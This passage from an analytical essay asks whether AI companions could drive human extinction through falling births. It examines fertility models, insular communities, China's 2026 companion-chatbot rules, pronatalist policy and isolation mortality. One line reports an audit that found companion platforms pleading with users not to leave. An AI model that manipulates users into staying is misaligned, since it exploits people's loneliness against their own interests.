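The 2.7 figure probably comes from treating each mother's family separately, so that daughters can have children only if their own mother also had at least one son. If women average m sons and m daughters, the chance of at least one son is 1 − e^−m, and the line replaces itself on average when m × (1 − e^−m) = 1. This gives m = 1.35, or 2.7 children. In the simulations, the father could come from any branch of the family, so a line that got through its first few generations could keep growing.

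A larger starting group also makes extinction much less likely. If one couple's line has a 94% chance of dying out at 2.1 children per woman, the chance that 100 separate lines all die out is 0.94^100, or about 0.2%. The chance would be even lower if the families could intermarry.

Inbreeding is another danger for small groups, because relatives are more likely to carry the same harmful genes and pass two copies to a child. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* modelled this for Neanderthals, starting with populations of 50 to 5,000. If inbreeding was as harmful to them as researchers have found it to be in modern humans, it put a population at risk in almost no scenario unless the population started with only 50 people. According to *Genetic load and extinction in peripheral populations*, harmful genes also spread more easily by chance in a small population. This can shrink the population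 further and leave it even more exposed to chance.

A minimum viable population is the size below which a population is unlikely to last. Another Neanderthal study, *Living on the edge*, counted a population as extinct once it fell below 5,000. That is a hundred times the size at which inbreeding became dangerous in the first study, so the minimum for humans is very uncertain. It also depends on how spread out people are. A population of 10,000 could probably last in one valley, but it might not if it were scattered across six continents in groups of 50.

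The choice of threshold affects when a population would reach it more than it affects the conclusion. At 0.8 children per woman, a population takes about 20 years to fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and about 165 years to fall from 10,000 to 50. Chance and inbreeding could wipe out a population that was already close to extinction, but they pose little danger to one of many millions.

### When some people keep having children

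The calculation so far is based on everyone in the world having the same birth rate. Suppose instead that 99% of people have about 1.05 children per woman, so their population halves every generation. The other 1% have about 3.15 children per woman, so their population grows by half every generation.

Of every 100 people at the start, 99 are in the majority and 1 is in the minority. A generation later there are 49.5 and 1.5, and after four generations 6.2 and 5.1. By the fifth generation the minority is larger, with 7.6 people to the majority's 3.1. The total is then about 11% of its original size, and it rises from there. If the population started at 8.2 billion, it would fall to almost 900 million about 150 years from now. It would be back to its original size after about 340 years, and nearly everyone would descend from the original 1%.

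This assumes that every child born into the minority stays in it, but some leave and live like everyone else. Retention is the share of children raised in a community who stay and keep its way of life. If the minority has 1.5 children for every adult and retention is two thirds, each generation is the same size as the last (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). At that birth rate, the minority grows only if retention is above two thirds.

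The next table shows the total population as a percentage of its starting size. People who leave the minority have as few children as the majority.

| Generation | All children stay | 80% stay | 60% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 26 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 9 | 1.0 |

With 80% retention the population still recovers, but the recovery starts later and from a lower point. With 60% it never recovers, though the minority slows the long-run decline to only about 10% per generation. The population would be about 80 million in the tenth generation and would take another 2,500 years to fall to 10,000.

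In general, a community that gains no converts grows only if its retention rate is above 2.1 divided by its fertility rate. That threshold is 53% for a community with four children per woman and 30% for one with seven. For humanity to die out through low births, every community on Earth would have to stay below its own threshold for as long as the decline lasted.

### Do children of large families have large families?

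The minority in this example could be a religious community, or everyone inclined by temperament to want more children. Collins and Page (2018) argued from the second possibility in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Studies of twins and families in countries with low birth rates suggest that genes account for about 20% to 40% of the differences in how many children people have. For example, some people may inherit a stronger wish for children, or a personality that makes them more likely to find a partner.

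If so, average fertility should drift upward, because large families supply more of the next generation. If three families have zero, two and four children, the average family has two children, but the average child comes from a family with 3.3, because four of the six children come from the largest family. In Denmark, the 8.8% of people born in 1968 and 1969 who had four or more siblings had 15.1% of the children born to everyone from those birth years.

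Collins and Page assumed that in each generation, fertility moves 30% of the way from the average family size to the size of the average child's family. With the random spread of family sizes in their model, the average child's family is always one child larger than the average family, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman per generation. They added this increase to the United Nations' model for countries that had finished their long decline in births. This raised projected world fertility in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, with the population at 12.4 billion and still growing.

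Fertility has not followed this path since then. The world rate has fallen from 2.52 children per woman in the early 2010s to about 2.25, close to what Collins and Page projected for the end of the century. American births have also kept falling. But an effect of 0.3 children over 30 years is only 0.1 per decade, which a change in culture could easily hide. Collins and Page acknowledged that cultural changes could speed up or slow down the rise.

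In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) replied to arguments of this kind by showing that a population can shrink forever even if some people have large families and their children usually do the same. In their example, one group of women averages 1.2 daughters and another averages 0.33. Children of the first group have an 80% chance of staying in it, and children of the second have a 25% chance of joining the first. Since 80% of 1.2 is 0.96, the high-fertility group doesn't quite replace itself. The low-fertility group soon becomes too small for the children who switch to make up the difference, and the whole population eventually shrinks by a little over 1% per generation.

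They also doubt that today's high-fertility groups will stay that way. In 48 mostly poorer countries, which have 60% of the world's births, they compared the number of children that women born at different times between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. They then divided people in India into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in towns, and the number fell in every group. Among both religious and non-religious women in the United States, those born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

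Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* helps explain how both sides can cite evidence. In 40 developing countries, the link between parents' and children's family sizes broke down when birth rates first began to fall, then strengthened as they kept falling. Inheritance may therefore have had little effect during the past century's decline in birth rates and may matter more after it. However, Arenberg and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the link is still weak in countries where the decline is over.

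In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson is suspicious of the idea that inherited fertility will reverse the fall in births now, since it didn't do so during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or in the past few centuries of falling births. One of the 2018 paper's two writers replied under his post that the doubt was fair and the question needs more research. But he said that anyone who expects culture to keep births low must explain how it can keep outweighing an effect that builds up with every generation.

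*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) presents the newest model, in which parents choose both how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their identity. In the model, communities with high fertility and high retention eventually make the total population grow again, and extinction is unlikely "even if fertility remains below replacement in every country". This is possible because a country's average fertility can be low while a small group inside it grows.

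But their result depends heavily on how they divide people up. The American population grows when they sort it by religion and shrinks when they sort it by race. The two versions also use different birth rates. The race version uses rates from 2023, while the religion version uses the number of children older women had when birth rates were higher. It puts Mormon fertility at 3.4 children, for example, while the essay *Demographic Collapse* suggests that it may already be near or below replacement level.

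Arenberg and colleagues have the stronger argument about growth, which is possible but not guaranteed. Showing that high-fertility groups can fail is enough to rule out a guaranteed recovery, but humanity would die out only if all of them failed. Data on large categories, such as rural Muslim women in southern India, are also weak evidence about small communities that work hard to stay different from their neighbours.

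### Communities that keep apart

The Amish, a Christian group who limit their use of modern technology, are the best-known example. They have more than six children per family. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, their population grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, even though a substantial share of their children left the community.

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the idea that underpopulation could cause extinction "100% false". He relied partly on projections that the world's population would grow for most of this century, but newer estimates put the peak earlier. His argument about the Amish doesn't depend on those projections. Amish families have about seven children each, and the Amish population doubles every twenty years, so if nothing changed there would be 450 million Amish in the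 United States by 2250.

If 280,000 Amish kept doubling every twenty years while everyone else immediately dropped to South Korea's 0.8 children per woman, the Amish would outnumber the rest of humanity after about 155 years. The world's population would fall to just under 120 million, close to the number in Kak's forecast, but would then grow instead of continuing toward zero.

A century and a half is a long time for a community to keep the same habits, and the Amish have grown up in a rich country that gives them customers, hospitals and peace. If that country fell apart, more of their children might die. Cuaresma and colleagues cite an estimate that where only 60% of children survive, replacement level is about 3.3 children per woman. A community with seven children per family would still be far above that level, but to maintain its size it would need 47% of its children to stay in the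 community instead of 30%.

A group with high fertility can still fail to grow if too many of its children leave. Families in the Quiverfull movement, conservative American Protestants who reject birth control, often have ten or more children. *Demographic Collapse* cites an estimate by Alexander that 80% of those children leave the movement. At ten children per woman, a group needs to keep 21% of them to maintain its size, so a movement that keeps 20% would shrink slightly despite its large families.

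In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson also expects the future to belong to very fertile, very insular communities, which shield their members from outside influence. He isn't sure that groups such as Mormons and Orthodox Jews can grow for long, because they live in close contact with the wider culture and many of their young people leave. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he forecasts that the economy will start to shrink in about 40 years and keep shrinking for several centuries. He expects the population to fall and then rise again through insular groups, which he compares to the early Christians in a declining Rome.

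Many people would find that recovery bleak. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a blog post replying to Hanson, says these communities clearly have so many children because they keep women at home and poorly educated. If that is the main reason, their fertility could fall quickly once women had other choices, as it has in most of the world. Hanson's forecast holds only if at least a few communities keep denying women those choices or find another way to keep families large.

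### Could AI companions reach these communities too?

AI companions could replace husbands and wives within an insular community, or make it easier for people to leave. The first seems less likely because most Amish churches restrict the internet, and many ultra-Orthodox rabbis approve only phones with filtered internet or none. Young people in these communities also tend to marry early, as their families and neighbours expect, which leaves them little time to form a relationship with a chatbot first.

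AI could lower births in these communities more by helping members leave than by replacing marriages. People who leave often lose nearly everyone they know, and the fear of being alone helps to keep doubters in. A chatbot on a hidden phone could let a doubting 17-year-old confide in private, ask questions that nobody at home will discuss, and get advice on finding a job and a flat. An AI companion might also make the first lonely year outside easier to bear.

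But retention would have to fall very far before the Amish population stopped growing. If the Amish now kept 85% of their children (a round number for illustration) and AI tripled the share who leave, from 15% to 45%, they would still keep 55%. At seven children per family, each generation would be nearly twice the size of the last.

AI companions could also make people more likely to stay in their communities. If most outsiders had AI partners, a young man who left would find it harder to meet a wife, and parents could use the outside world as a warning. Communities could also commission AI tutors that taught their own beliefs, as some already run their own schools and newspapers. No one seems to have studied which of these effects would be stronger.

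The hardest problem for the extinction argument is that AI companions would change who has children. If they mostly prevent births among people who find them hard to resist, the next generation will come mostly from parents who resisted. Some will have resisted because of strict religious rules, some because they strongly wanted a family, and some because they disliked talking to machines. If these parents pass on even part of that resistance, the same product should attract a smaller share of each generation. Companies could respond by making AI companions more appealing, much faster than a new generation can grow up. But to end the species, AI companions would have to attract nearly everyone in every community, including people whose parents and grandparents had all resisted them.

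## Would societies correct the decline in time?

The last of the seven premises is that nobody corrects the decline, whether through policy, technology or a change in attitudes. China acted against AI companions only a few years after they became popular, and its rules are the best example so far of what a government might do.

### China's rules on AI companions

In April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other government bodies issued rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua. Customer-service bots, study aids and work assistants are exempt if they don't maintain an emotional relationship with the user.

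The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Companies may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users to watch the time. If someone shows signs of dependence, a pop-up must remind them that they are talking to an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, without the pleas to stay that De Freitas's audit found on companion platforms.

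The rules also require a chatbot to try to calm a user in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help. If the user seems about to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

Minors get the strictest protection. Companies cannot offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other kind of companion. Parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending.

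In China, a company must send regulators a safety assessment when it launches an AI companion, and another if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators can also order a company to shut the service down, which is a much bigger threat to a firm the size of ByteDance.

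Adults are still allowed to have an AI boyfriend or girlfriend, so the people most likely to form couples and have children face reminders and pop-ups but no ban.

The Cyberspace Administration of China asked for comments on the draft in December 2025 (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The draft had several stricter provisions that are missing from the final rules. It covered any emotional interaction, sustained or not, required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, and banned companions that imitate an elderly user's relatives. The commentary *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* (2026) calls the final version far more watered-down and suggests that regulators listened to industry. That is mostly right, but the final rules add fines and are tougher on companions for minors, which the draft allowed with a guardian's consent.

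### What happened when the rules took effect

The largest companies did more than the rules required. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and Alibaba closed the one in Qianwen on 15 July. ByteDance ended the companion feature in Doubao the same day, but gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app for AI characters. The companies may have found it simpler to remove these features from their general assistants than to check every user's age and emotional state.

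ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Li Linlin, 24, who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words in two years. Others tried to revive their partners by uploading old chats to other apps. Sixth Tone reports that users who had left Doubao and Qianwen moved to several smaller chatbots, which began to require proof of identity.

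No penalties under the new rules seem to be public yet. Regulators had already acted against individual apps, mostly over sexual content. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of the chat app Zhumengdao over suggestive material that harmed minors.

The closures also give researchers a chance to measure for the first time whether people who lose an AI partner start looking for a human one. They could compare Doubao's companion users with similar people whose apps stayed open, though the comparison would be imperfect because many of those who lost a companion soon found another.

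### Is the birth rate the reason?

Neither the rules nor the draft mentions births, marriage or population. Xinhua says the rules are meant to curb emotional dependence, and cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. Some of them may have been describing a passing mood, but the officials' concern about the figure is understandable.

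Commentators have inferred a second motive for the rules from China's falling population and low birth rate. The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026) reports that the population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running, to 1.405 billion, with a record low of 5.63 births per 1,000 people. Harrison Dupré's *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal and The Economist, presents the shortage of babies as a core reason for the rules. The article quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies Chinese AI and thinks officials dislike chatbots that could take people "out of the marriage market" and also fear addiction and psychological harm.

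Sheehan knows the subject well, but this is an outsider's reading of what officials want. In February, Singer and Sheehan explained the draft without mentioning births in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026). They traced it to China's long campaign against gaming and internet addiction among the young, and to American lawsuits over suicides, which Chinese policy experts often discuss. But Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the worry about marriage to officials themselves. ABC News reports that many Chinese people suspect the same.

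The rules fit the protective motive better than a wish to raise births. A government that mainly wanted more babies would have restricted AI partners for people in their twenties and thirties, yet the only outright ban protects minors. The rules also encourage companies to expand AI companionship for the elderly and AI care for children. Concern about births may well have helped the rules pass, but there is no direct evidence that it shaped them.

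Sheehan imagined 15 million Chinese women having no children a few years from now because their partner is a chatbot. That would be a little under a tenth of Chinese women aged 20 to 39, so births might fall by about the same share. But births in China have already fallen by more than half since 2016, from about 18 million a year to about 8 million, and AI companions can have caused very little of that drop.

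Laws elsewhere are meant to keep people safe, not to affect births. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and New York has one too. Like China's law, California's requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, suggest breaks and refer suicidal users to help, as Singer and Sheehan explain. But California requires the break reminders after three hours instead of two, and only for users known to be minors. It also relies on users suing companies, whereas China relies on its regulator. The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in general, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans systems that cause serious harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability.

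Still, governments acted before there was proof of a social disaster, which counts against the premise that nobody will intervene. It does not show that intervention can bring births back.

### How well governments can raise births

Even a complete ban on AI companions would not return birth rates to replacement level, because they were well below it in most rich countries before AI companions existed. Governments would also have to get people to have more children, which many have already tried to do.

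Paying parents has measurably raised births. From 1988 to 1997, the Canadian province of Quebec paid families up to C$8,000 after a birth, with the largest sums for third and later children. The economist Kevin Milligan compared Quebec with the rest of Canada and estimated that the payments raised fertility by about 12% on average, and by 25% among families who qualified for the full amount. Spain paid €2,500 per birth from 2007 to 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová found that births rose by 3% when the payment began and fell by 6% when it ended. In both places, some parents may have had children sooner rather than having more of them.

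These effects are much too small to stop the decline. A country with 1.4 children per woman needs 50% more births to reach 2.1, and South Korea, at about 0.8, needs over 160% more. A lasting rise of 12% would bring the country at 1.4 to just under 1.6. By the formula for population decline, its population would halve in about 70 years instead of about 50.

Hungary has one of the most ambitious programmes to raise birth rates. Its government says it spends around 5% of national income on families. It introduced large loans for married couples that it writes off after a third child, and exempted mothers of four from income tax for life. Fertility rose from about 1.2 children per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, and supporters of such policies often cited this as a success, but by 2024 fertility had fallen below 1.4 again. In the Czech Republic, which had no comparable campaign, fertility rose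 from 1.4 to 1.8 and fell back to 1.4 over the same years, so much of Hungary's rise might have happened without the programme.

South Korea's record is worse. Its governments spent more than 280 trillion won (over $200 billion) on low fertility between 2006 and 2021, though that total includes housing and other programmes only loosely connected with births. Fertility fell from 1.13 in 2006 to 0.72 in 2023, and has since recovered only to roughly its 2021 level.

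Force can raise births faster, but not for long. In 1966 Romania's communist government banned most abortions in a country with little contraception, and fertility jumped from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman in a year. Women found ways around the ban, and by the early 1980s fertility had fallen back to about 2. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions. A government that copied Romania would do terrible harm and probably still not get a lasting recovery.

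Most of these policies also work by helping couples afford children. If AI companions stopped people from forming couples, money for parents would come too late to help many of them. Restricting companions, or paying single people enough to raise a child, would address the cause more directly. No government has tried either on a large enough scale to show whether it raises births.

### Has any country recovered?

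Pessimists can point out that lifetime family sizes have never recovered in the 27 countries that Spears and colleagues examined. Annual fertility rates have sometimes recovered briefly. Sweden's rose from about 1.6 children per woman in the early 1980s to 2.1 in 1990, helped by generous parental leave, but had fallen to 1.5 by the end of the 1990s.

Kazakhstan is a partial exception. Its annual fertility rate fell to about 1.8 in the late 1990s, then rose above 3 by 2021 and has stayed well above replacement. But the drop was shallow and happened during the economic collapse that followed the end of the Soviet Union. Part of the later rise came from the emigration of ethnic Russians and Germans, who tended to have smaller families. No country seems to have risen from about 1.3 back to 2.1 and stayed there.

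Optimists reply that no country has yet been forced to reverse its population decline. Japan has had low fertility for half a century and still has more than 120 million people. Its governments have treated the decline as one problem to weigh against others, such as pensions, defence and debt. A country that had lost nine tenths of its people might treat parenthood as its most important job and pay a full salary for it. People might also want children more once children were rare, or once the survival of their language and nation plainly depended on having them.

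This argument has some merit, but a shrinking country would also find it harder to act. If women had 1.2 children each and life expectancy rose to 100, as in one of the projections by Spears and colleagues, people over 65 would eventually outnumber those of working age. Most voters would be past having children, and support for parents would compete with pensions and elder care for the taxes of a small workforce. A threat to the nation also gives any one couple little reason to have a third child, since their child alone won't save it. Nobody has faced such a threat, so we don't know whether people would respond well.

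A better argument for optimism is that humanity would survive if a single country of five million people returned to replacement-level fertility and stayed there, even if every other government failed to do the same.

Societies also have a lot of time to correct the decline. If the whole world averaged 1.4 children per woman for a century before any remedy worked, there would still be about two billion people. Even at South Korea's current rate, there would be more than 300 million, about as many as live in the United States today.

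### The argument from time

Technology could also change the problem entirely in that time. Scott Alexander argues this in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, written in 2022 shortly before ChatGPT came out, where he says his "real argument is that 2100 is not a real year". Unless something else kills us first, he expects AI or genetic engineering for intelligence to transform the world before then, so much that today's birth rates will be no use for predicting what comes after. He gives only a 5 to 10% chance that neither will happen.

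The argument doesn't depend on Alexander's confidence about AI this century. If the chance of a technological change big enough to overturn population trends were only 5% per decade, the chance of going 40 decades without one would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. Such a change would therefore probably interrupt a decline that needs four centuries to finish. At 1% per decade, though, the chance of no such change in four centuries would be 67%, so a sceptic about technology can still reject the argument. Progress in AI since 2022 has made that scepticism harder to defend.

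Medicine could also slow the decline. If doctors could stop ageing, so that everyone kept a young adult's risk of death of roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, a population with no births would take about 700 years to halve. Nobody knows when anti-ageing treatments, artificial wombs or robot nannies will exist, but people have centuries to develop them.

Jones's model suggests that a shrinking population could invent too little to save itself. Alexander thinks population matters less to innovation than the tendency of discoveries to get harder. He reasons that if this tendency alone cut innovation to 10% of its current level by 2100, a 30% fall in population would lower it only to 7%. This is reasonable for a mild decline over a few decades, but a 99% fall in population would reduce innovation far more, unless AI did the research.

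The argument is weaker still when AI is also the supposed cause of the decline. Alexander was writing about low birth rates in general, a slow trend that AI would interrupt from outside. Here, the same progress that might bring robot nannies would also bring AI partners far more appealing than today's, and probably sooner, because a better companion needs only better software while an artificial womb needs years of medical trials. AI could therefore speed up the decline before it offers any remedy.

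AI could also remove much of the pressure to correct population decline. Alexander points out that people can't consistently fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines. He uses this to calm worries about ageing societies, and he is right that robots could do the work of missing young people. But governments worry about low birth rates largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could fill those roles, a government could let its population shrink without much harm to itself, and might have less reason to listen to the people who remained.

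Alexander does not claim the transformation will be good. He jokes about a cloud of microscopic death robots replacing the solar system. If the world changes beyond recognition by 2100, humanity is very unlikely to be dying out from a lack of babies in 2500, but something else could kill everyone much sooner.

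## Routes to extinction that do not depend on birth rates

Even if births stayed at today's level, losing human relationships to AI might still endanger humanity through early deaths, failed child-rearing or lost cooperation.

### Deaths from isolation

People with few close relationships tend to die sooner. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of 7.5 years, and found that people with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving.

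The 50% difference is in the odds of survival. The difference in the risk of dying is smaller, though people often quote it as 50%. On average, 29% of the participants died during the studies. If half of them had strong relationships and half had weak ones, the result implies that about 25% of those with strong relationships died, compared with 33% of those with weak ones. The odds of survival were then 3 to 1 for the first group and 2 to 1 for the second, a 50% difference, but the second group's risk of death was only a third higher.

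The gap in survival depended on what researchers measured. People who lived with others had 19% higher odds of survival than people who lived alone, though this difference could be due to chance. People who weren't lonely had 45% higher odds than people who were. The gap was widest, at 91%, for measures that combined factors such as marriage, number of friends and how often people took part in social life.

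Illness can also cut people off from their friends, which would produce a link even if isolation were harmless. Holt-Lunstad and her colleagues found a similar link whether or not people were already ill when the studies began, which makes that explanation less likely. But researchers can't randomly assign people to live in isolation, so the size of the causal effect remains uncertain.

Later studies mostly found smaller differences. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral* describes a second meta-analysis by Holt-Lunstad and others, which covered 70 studies and 3.4 million people. In it, the risk of death was 29% higher for socially isolated people, 26% higher for lonely people and 32% higher for people living alone. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, which pooled 86 studies of older adults, reports increases ranging from 14% for loneliness to 35% for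 isolation.

The newest large study, *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* (Akinyemi, Eze and colleagues, 2026), used medical records to match 28,944 patients whose doctors had noted loneliness or a related problem with similar patients who had no such record. Within five years, 11.3% of the first group and 9.7% of the second had died. The related problems included burn-out and trouble adjusting to a new stage of life, so the study is weaker evidence about loneliness itself.

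None of this shows what would happen to people who replaced their friends with AI. Holt-Lunstad and her colleagues left out studies of support from anything other than a person, such as a pet or a god. They describe two ways relationships might protect health. Friends can help someone through a crisis, and belonging to a group can encourage healthy habits and give a person a role that matters. An AI companion could call an ambulance when a widower fell and remind him to take his pills, but it would have more trouble giving him a place in a family or a choir.

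WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) estimates that loneliness affects one person in six and is linked to more than 871,000 deaths a year. That is about 1.5% of all deaths. The death figure covers 2014 to 2019, according to Down To Earth's *Loneliness global health crisis, 1 in 6 affected in last decade*, so AI companions can have contributed very little to it. Even if loneliness killed ten times as many people, the world would still have tens of millions more births than deaths every year.

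Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI companions left every adult socially isolated, and that this raised their risk of death by 30%. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a 30% increase would give each person the risk of someone about three years older. People would live about three years less on average. That would be a huge loss, but if births held steady, the population would end up only about 4% smaller.

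Most of the extra deaths from isolation would come too late to affect the size of the next generation. Replacement depends on the share of girls who live long enough to have children, which is about 98% in Britain. Even if isolation raised the death rate of girls and young women by half, 97% would still live that long, and the replacement level would rise only from 2.10 to 2.12 births per woman.

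Isolation is dangerous before old age too. *Loneliness as health risk* notes that in Holt-Lunstad's second meta-analysis, the link between isolation and death was stronger in studies whose participants averaged under 65. Akinyemi and colleagues found that the extra risk lasted for all five years studied among adults under 65 but faded among older ones. But so few people die in their twenties and thirties that even a large percentage increase means few extra deaths. At today's world birth rate, deaths alone would halve the population every generation only if more than half of all girls died before having children.

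The 2010 meta-analysis excluded suicides, which kill more young people than heart disease does. Aguilera Katayama's extinction model includes them. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. If AI companions somehow caused a permanent tenfold increase, roughly one death in ten would be a suicide. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but humanity would survive it. AI companions may also prevent some suicides. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* mentions a study of young Replika users in which 3% said the chatbot had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts.

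### Children without steady carers

Failures in child-rearing could be more dangerous than deaths in old age, because they affect people before they become parents. The best evidence on what happens to children without steady carers comes from Romania. A 1966 abortion ban helped fill the country's orphanages, and more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions when the communist government fell in 1989.

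In 2000, the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the first randomised trial of foster care for children living in institutions. They selected 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions in Bucharest. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project trained and paid, and left the rest in their usual care. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

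At age four and a half, the average IQ was about 73 for the children in usual care, 81 for the foster children and 109 for the children who had never lived in an institution. The researchers also tested for secure attachment, meaning that a child seeks comfort from a familiar adult when upset and can calm down. At three and a half, about 18% of the children in usual care were securely attached, compared with 49% of the foster children and 65% of those who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to a foster family before they were about two generally did best.

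Because the researchers assigned the children at random, the differences between the foster children and those in usual care show that family care helped. But foster care changed nearly everything about a child's life at once, from food and toys to the number of adults, so the trial can't show which part mattered most.

Brookings, an American think tank, cites the orphanages as a warning against handing child care to AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the carers in the orphanages were human. They worked in shifts, each looking after a dozen or more children on a fixed timetable, so a baby had no particular adult who came when it cried. An AI carer could give one child all its attention, day and night, for years. The Romanian results would apply only if the AI shared the orphanages' faults by responding poorly to the child, changing from week to week, or being unable to hold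 and soothe a baby.

Today's AI would fail on at least the last of these, and companies could also make it fail on the second. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to "product sunsetting", in which a company shuts its product down, among the harmful traits of AI companions. A three-year-old whose main carer disappeared because a firm went bankrupt might suffer much like a child who loses a parent.

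It is harder to say whether a machine can respond well enough. In an experiment published in 2003, Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues found that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person played with them, but not from recordings of the same person. In a 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry and others, two-year-olds learned new words about as well from a person on a live video call as from one sitting with them, but failed to learn them from a recording. They seemed to need someone to react to them, whether or not that person was in the room, and an AI system can react.

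Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a more direct test, in which Nozawa and colleagues put robots that were warm and pleasant to touch into homes with children. Although the robots couldn't speak, the children bonded with them within days and used them for comfort and security while their mothers were away. Because these children already had mothers, the experiment shows only that a robot can help during a short separation, not that it can raise a child alone.

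Jedlička also points out that evolution and culture have shaped how parents behave, whereas companies are likely to design AI carers for profit. A carer that kept a child happily occupied for as many hours as possible might prepare the child poorly for leaving home.

Extinction by this route would require a generation of children to grow up unable to raise children themselves, not just unhappy or slow to learn. The Bucharest participants are in their mid-twenties, so the project can't yet show what kind of parents they will be. The nearest evidence comes from the 1960s, when the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues studied female rhesus monkeys that had grown up without mothers or companions of their own age. Many neglected or attacked their first infant, and some killed it, but many treated a second infant better.

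Humans have more ways to make up for a bad start. A woman who had no mother can learn to care for a baby from a neighbour, a nurse or a book, and many people who had terrible childhoods raise their children well. The extinction argument also assumes, without explaining why, that AI carers could keep a whole generation alive to adulthood but could not do the same for that generation's children. If machines could raise babies and people no longer could, humanity would depend on the machines, and would die out only if they later stopped working or stopped caring for children.

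### The mice of Universe 25

People who warn that comfort and isolation could end a species often cite a colony of mice. On 9 July 1968, John B. Calhoun, who studied animal behaviour at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square. The pen, which he called Universe 25, had unlimited food and water, no predators, and enough nesting space for 3,840 mice.

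Calhoun's mouse population at first doubled about every 55 days, and by day 315 there were 620 mice. Then growth slowed to a doubling every 145 days, although most of the space was still empty. The population peaked at 2,200 on day 560. The last mouse to survive infancy was born around day 600. By June 1972 only 122 mice were left, all too old to breed, and Calhoun calculated that the last male would die in May 1973.

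Calhoun thought the mice had run out of social roles. In the wild, young mice that fail to win a territory leave, but these mice couldn't. Males that kept losing fights gave up and huddled in the middle of the pen. Males with territories grew exhausted by constant challenges and stopped defending them, so nursing females did the fighting. These females often attacked or abandoned their own young. Many pups died, and those that lived had left their mothers too early to learn normal behaviour. Some of the males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", ate, slept and groomed their perfect coats, but never fought or courted.

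When researchers moved some of these mice out of the crowded colony into new pens with plenty of room, most still failed to breed, even with partners that had grown up normally. Calhoun took this to mean that a population could permanently lose its social skills and die out despite abundant resources. In *Death Squared*, his 1973 paper on the colony, he saw no logical reason why the same thing couldn't happen to humans.

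In the 1970s, people read the experiment as a warning about overpopulation. Now that birth rates have fallen, people more often read it as a warning about population decline. Writers compare the mice called the beautiful ones to young men who stay at home with their screens, since both live comfortably and have no interest in courtship.

But the mice withdrew because they had too much company and couldn't get away from it, whereas someone who prefers a chatbot to a girlfriend may have too little human company and can leave the house. If anything, an AI companion would offer the kind of refuge the mice lacked.

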